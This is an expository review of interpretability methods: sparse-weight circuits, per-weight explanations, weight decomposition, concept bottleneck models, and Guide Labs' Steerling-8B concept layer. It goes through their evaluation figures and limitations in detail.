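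Zhang fixed some of the same problems differently in image transformers. Zhang required the circuit search to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and prevented LayerNorm from amplifying signals beyond their normal level. To check the resulting circuits, Zhang set 70 per cent of a model's weights to zero without retraining it, then restored only the deleted weights inside the original model's circuit for one class. Across 100 classes, this reversed 93 per cent of the total damage. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42 per cent. For alligators, deleting the weights reduced accuracy from 92 to 48 per cent, and restoring those in the circuit returned it to 92.

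These circuits evidently contain what the model needs, but Zhang pruned the models only after training. Training the same image transformer with sparse weights from the start would show whether that makes its circuits smaller.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked for a short rule describing where in a text each individual weight matters, rather than searching for circuits.

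A language model can easily write a rule that fits one sample of text by chance. The researchers therefore tested each rule on ten fresh samples, and called a weight robustly interpretable only if its average score was reliably high enough. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models:

| Model | Passed on the original text (%) | Passed on one fresh sample (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
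| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, ordinary | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The ratio between sparse and ordinary models grows as the test gets stricter. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The model from Gao and colleagues was trained on code, where simple rules about nearby tokens may work better than in ordinary prose.

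The paper's abstract gives the interpretable share of a sparse model's weights as 12 to 31 per cent, which matches none of the columns. Each end of that range lies between the corresponding rates for one fresh sample (17.2 and 35.3 per cent) and the robust rates (9.6 and 15.0 per cent). The robust rates are safer to use because they depend least on which text the researchers chose.

Weights with a large effect on the loss were easier to explain, and about a quarter of them passed the robust test in the sparse models. Ordinary models have very few such weights because they spread computation over many more connections. This is partly why they are hard to interpret, but it also means each weight has a smaller effect for the test to measure.

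Individual weights can show details that a neuron's label leaves out. For example, one neuron in the Python model fires mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Among these weights, the method found separate rules for numbers with one, two and three digits, which the label "detects numbers" would omit.

Still, 85 to 90 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no robust explanation. Some probably have roles that the rules can't express, and others have effects too small to measure. Counting the zero weights as explained makes the explained share much higher, even though they contribute nothing to the model's output.

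### Getting sparse parts from an existing model

Training a sparse model from scratch may not be the only way to get sparse connections. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each weight matrix W in a trained model with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Factoring a weight matrix W can reduce the number of nonzero weights even when W has no zeros. A 4 by 4 matrix of ones has 16 nonzero weights, but it is the product of a column of four ones and a row of four ones, which have eight in total. Factoring in effect inserts new units between the inputs and outputs, and researchers can search for circuits among them. Pruning can't add them because it only removes connections between existing units.

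Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The loss was 3.90 nats at first, and adjusting the remaining weights lowered it to 3.44. They also trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million, and its loss was 3.45. The replacement needed 21 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while the new model needed 2.9 billion.

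The two models had circuits of similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly affected its performance or even improved it, so the search had not found what the model depended on. Removing the replacement model's circuit hurt its performance on all four tasks.

Yan and colleagues did not directly test the models that Gao and colleagues built. About a third of the weights in their sparse model were nonzero, compared with as few as one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' models, and they did not limit its activations. Decomposition also has weaknesses. Different settings can produce different units from the same matrix, and the replacement only approximates the original model. In Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, the researchers replaced only one matrix.

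## Language models that predict through named concepts (2020–2026)

Sparse weights leave an analyst with fewer connections to read, but the analyst still has to work out what each node represents. Unlike Backpack and codebook models, a concept bottleneck fixes those meanings in advance. Its designers choose a list of concepts that people understand, train a network to score each one, and compute the answer from the scores alone:

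x → c → y

Here x is the input, c is the list of concept scores and y is the answer. For example, a bird classifier might first estimate whether the wings are grey and the beak is hooked, then use these estimates to choose a species. If the second step is a weighted sum, an analyst can see exactly how much each concept contributed.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the method for classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on bird photographs and knee X-rays. Their bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on the X-rays and somewhat less accurate on the birds.

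### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argued that a model doesn't have to be less accurate to be interpretable. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple enough to read. She also argued that an explanation added after training can't match an opaque model perfectly, because a perfect explanation could replace the model.

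Much of Rudin's evidence came from tables in which every column already had a meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. The main reply is that images and text are different, because a single pixel or token means little by itself. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* similarly describes simple transparent models as effective for some tasks but not expressive enough for complex language tasks.

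A concept bottleneck avoids this reply because its first step turns an image or a text into a table of meaningful scores. This works only if each score measures what its name suggests and the scores together cover everything the task needs.

### Leakage and side channels

Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which is called leakage. Suppose two species of bird both have grey wings, and no concept on the list distinguishes them. Training could push the "grey wings" score to 0.90 for one species and 0.95 for the other. An analyst would read both scores as "yes", but the second step could use the difference to tell the species apart. The analyst would then see the correct contribution from "grey wings" but misunderstand why it mattered.

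One remedy is to train the second step on the true concept labels, which are exactly 0 or 1 and so can't carry hidden signals. But then the model loses any useful information that isn't on the list of concepts, so strict bottlenecks often reduce accuracy.

Later designs added a side channel, z, for everything else:

y = f(c, z)

This removes much of the need for leakage, but the model could then send the whole answer through z and bypass the concepts. CB-LLM, a 2025 language model with a side channel, uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from that channel. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes such hybrids as giving up some of the guarantee in exchange for better performance.

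### A list of 33,000 concepts

The largest model of this kind in the literature covered here is Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs built it. The company sells this approach and offers the model through a product called Clarity. Guide Labs' chief executive, Adebayo, argued in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that reverse engineering trained models had failed to produce systems that people can reliably steer and understand.

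Nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for a general language model, so Guide Labs made one automatically:

1. A language model attached short tags, such as "video games" or "neutral tone", to 44 million passages. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. The researchers grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. A language model named the rest.
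3. They trained a smaller model to label any passage with the resulting 33,732 concepts, and used it to label about 11 billion passages.

To check the names, the researchers showed people the words most strongly associated with each concept. Nine people first judged 100 concepts, finding a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of their judgements and noise in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated names for 34 concepts on a five-point scale, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less.

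This is good evidence that the names usually fit the words, but it doesn't show that the labels on individual passages are right. A language model that checked those labels gave them an average score of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

### Splitting each score into three parts

Steerling-8B has 32 ordinary transformer layers, followed by a concept layer and then the matrix that scores each possible token. It is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens, one block of 64 at a time. The concept layer does not depend on diffusion, and the researchers also added it to models that predict the next token.

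The concept layer splits the transformer's final state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, represents named concepts. Each concept has a fixed vector and a score between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its score. The second part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

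Because the last matrix is linear, the score of any token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the token's row in the matrix. Suppose the token is "oven". If the concept "baking" has a score of 0.9 and its vector adds 4 points to "oven" at full strength, it contributes 3.6 points. If "kitchen appliances" contributes 1 point, the unnamed concepts 2.4 and the residual 1, the total is 8.

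This split is exact only because the residual makes up any difference. For example, 8 equals both 4.6 + 2.4 + 1 and 0.1 + 0.1 + 7.8. With the residual included, the three parts add up to h, so the last matrix receives the same numbers as it would without the concept layer. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* nevertheless describes the layer as removing the direct path from the transformer to the output. Whether the split is informative therefore depends on training.

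Training rewards concept scores that match the labels. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its scores for the tokens that it has to fill in:

passage score = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Three tokens with a score of 0.5 give a passage score of 0.875. A second term trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the labelled concepts leave out, and a third discourages the named and unnamed parts from carrying the same information. Training also randomly drops some of the residual so the model learns not to rely on it.

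To limit leakage, the researchers replaced k̂ with the version implied by the labels, so that the output could not use hidden signals in the scores. They did this all the time at first, half the time by the middle of the main training run, and not at all by the end of a later stage. In a smaller model, they reduced the replacement to zero during the main run. The model performed just as well, so performance alone would not have revealed that its concept vectors fitted their names much less closely, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

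### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. Its size grows in proportion to the model's width, while the transformer grows with the square of the width and with the number of layers, so the concept layer's share shrinks in larger models. Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1 per cent in the largest ones. This overhead is far smaller than that of sparse weights.

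Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the layer to test whether it also makes them worse. They fitted power laws to the best loss at each level of compute. Ten times as much compute reduced the loss of ordinary next-token models by about 13 per cent and that of concept models by about 15 per cent. For diffusion models, the reductions were 11 per cent without the layer and 15 per cent with it. They conclude that concepts impose a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases.

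The smallest concept models started at a disadvantage because their transformer had 9 million parameters and their concept layer had 74 million. This disadvantage shrank as the models grew, so the faster improvement probably doesn't mean that concepts help. Still, the performance penalty for using concepts did not grow within the range tested.

That range is narrower than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The concept models in the comparison used between 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a 31-fold range. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B itself, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. The fitted law predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close for such a large extrapolation. But the comparison has no ordinary model of that size trained on the same data, so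 it doesn't show how well Steerling-8B would have done without concepts.

The researchers instead compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table shows average scores before and after training to follow instructions. The scores in the two columns come from different sets of tests.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
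| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, the other models averaged 57.8 per cent and Steerling-8B scored 6 points lower. That is a relative gap of about 11 per cent, roughly the 10 per cent that Madsen and colleagues report. After instruction training, the other models averaged 45.4 per cent and the relative gap was about 26 per cent. All of the other models are old by the standards of late 2026.

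The comparison can't show how much the concept layer itself lowers performance, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses came from its training. During the main training run, the researchers masked too much of the text, and the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. A later stage of training repaired much of this damage.

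### How much of a prediction has a name?

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each token's score comes from concepts:

concept share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

In the "oven" example, this is 7 out of 8, or 87.5 per cent. Steerling-8B's average was 87.6 per cent before instruction training and 89.3 per cent afterwards, which leaves 11 to 12 per cent for the residual.

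This measure combines named and unnamed concepts. If the named concepts had contributed 0.6 points to "oven" and the unnamed ones 6.4, the share would still be 87.5 per cent. A reverse engineer therefore can't use the figure to work out how much of a prediction passes through the 33,732 concepts that people can look up.

The measure also ignores whether the parts cancel out. If named concepts add 5 points, unnamed concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concept share is 90 per cent, even though the residual equals half the final score of 2.

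Removing the residual tests its importance more directly. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests. But a smaller model trained without a residual from the start performed much worse. On a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, where guessing gives 25 per cent, it scored about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the version with a residual. The residual may matter more during training than afterwards, or the standard tests may not detect the information it carries.

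The evidence that the model's concepts match their names is mixed. Guide Labs reports that the model detects them in new text with an AUC of 96.2 per cent, which means that a passage with a given concept scores higher than one without it about 96 per cent of the time. But the answers counted as correct came from the automatic labels, so the figure measures agreement with the labelling model.

The paper's measure of detection, an average loss of 0.002, is hard to interpret because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. If eight concepts apply to a passage, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also have a loss of about 0.002.

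Another measure is how well a concept's name fits the tokens that its vector promotes most. For Steerling-8B before instruction training, a language model rated this fit at 3.77 out of 5 on average, where 3 means a partial match and 4 a mostly good one. The same language model had named the concepts, so its ratings may be too high.

All four measures in the scaling study improved with compute, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that models become easier to understand as they grow. But Steerling-8B did slightly worse on two of the measures than the trend predicted for its compute. Its concept share was 87.6 per cent instead of 91.5, and its match between vectors and names was 3.77 instead of 3.87. It kept the named and unnamed parts separate better than predicted, but instruction training nearly doubled the measured overlap between them.

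Guide Labs made all these measurements itself. One outside reader, simulus, objected that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The objection, in a comment headed *Steerling-8B* in *simulus shortform*, is an argument that simulus did not test. The concept vectors do enter the calculation of every score, but if researchers changed a concept's score and then recalculated the residual, the residual would cancel the change exactly. A concept's effect is therefore well defined only if the residual stays fixed.

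### What is left to reverse engineer

Steerling-8B makes the last step of a prediction easier to read. The final state is 4,096 unnamed numbers. After the later stage of training, the concept layer represents each state with at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, plus the residual. For the named concepts, an analyst doesn't have to search for a direction and guess what it means, as they would with a sparse autoencoder.

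The unnamed concepts still need post hoc interpretation. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* identifies them by looking at the tokens their vectors make more likely, much as an analyst would with features found after training. To save memory, Guide Labs built all 101,196 unnamed vectors from 256 shared directions, so the vectors overlap heavily. The named vectors outnumber the 4,096 dimensions by about eight to one, so some of them must overlap too.

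Knowing the concept layer's vectors in advance is an advantage, but the vectors overlap, so the same state can have more than one description. If three concepts have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the state (1, 1) could be the first two together or the third alone. The model's scores determine which description the analyst sees. Madsen and colleagues write that the layer avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector, but separate vectors can still overlap.

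The larger limitation is that the concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers. These still have ordinary attention heads and MLPs, and nothing makes their neurons or connections simpler. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the concept "French cities" contributes most of the score. The analyst learns which kind of word the model would produce, but not how it recognised the question or where it stored the answer. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee covers particular questions about the output and does not make every neuron or attention head understandable.

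Steering experiments also suggest that the earlier layers may not use the concept vectors the same way the output does. The researchers added a concept's vector to the transformer's activity at several layers and checked whether the text moved towards that concept. This often worked after the main training run, but many of the less common concepts didn't respond, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The text also became less fluent. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failures to the model never having seen such changes during training.

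They then trained the model to respond to added vectors, which improved the strength of the concept and the quality of the text. The overall steering score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version of the model.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered an ordinary language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. The final step of Steerling-8B can't behave like this, because doubling a concept's score there always doubles its contribution. However, the layers before it are nonlinear, so a vector with a clear name at the output may have a different effect when added earlier.
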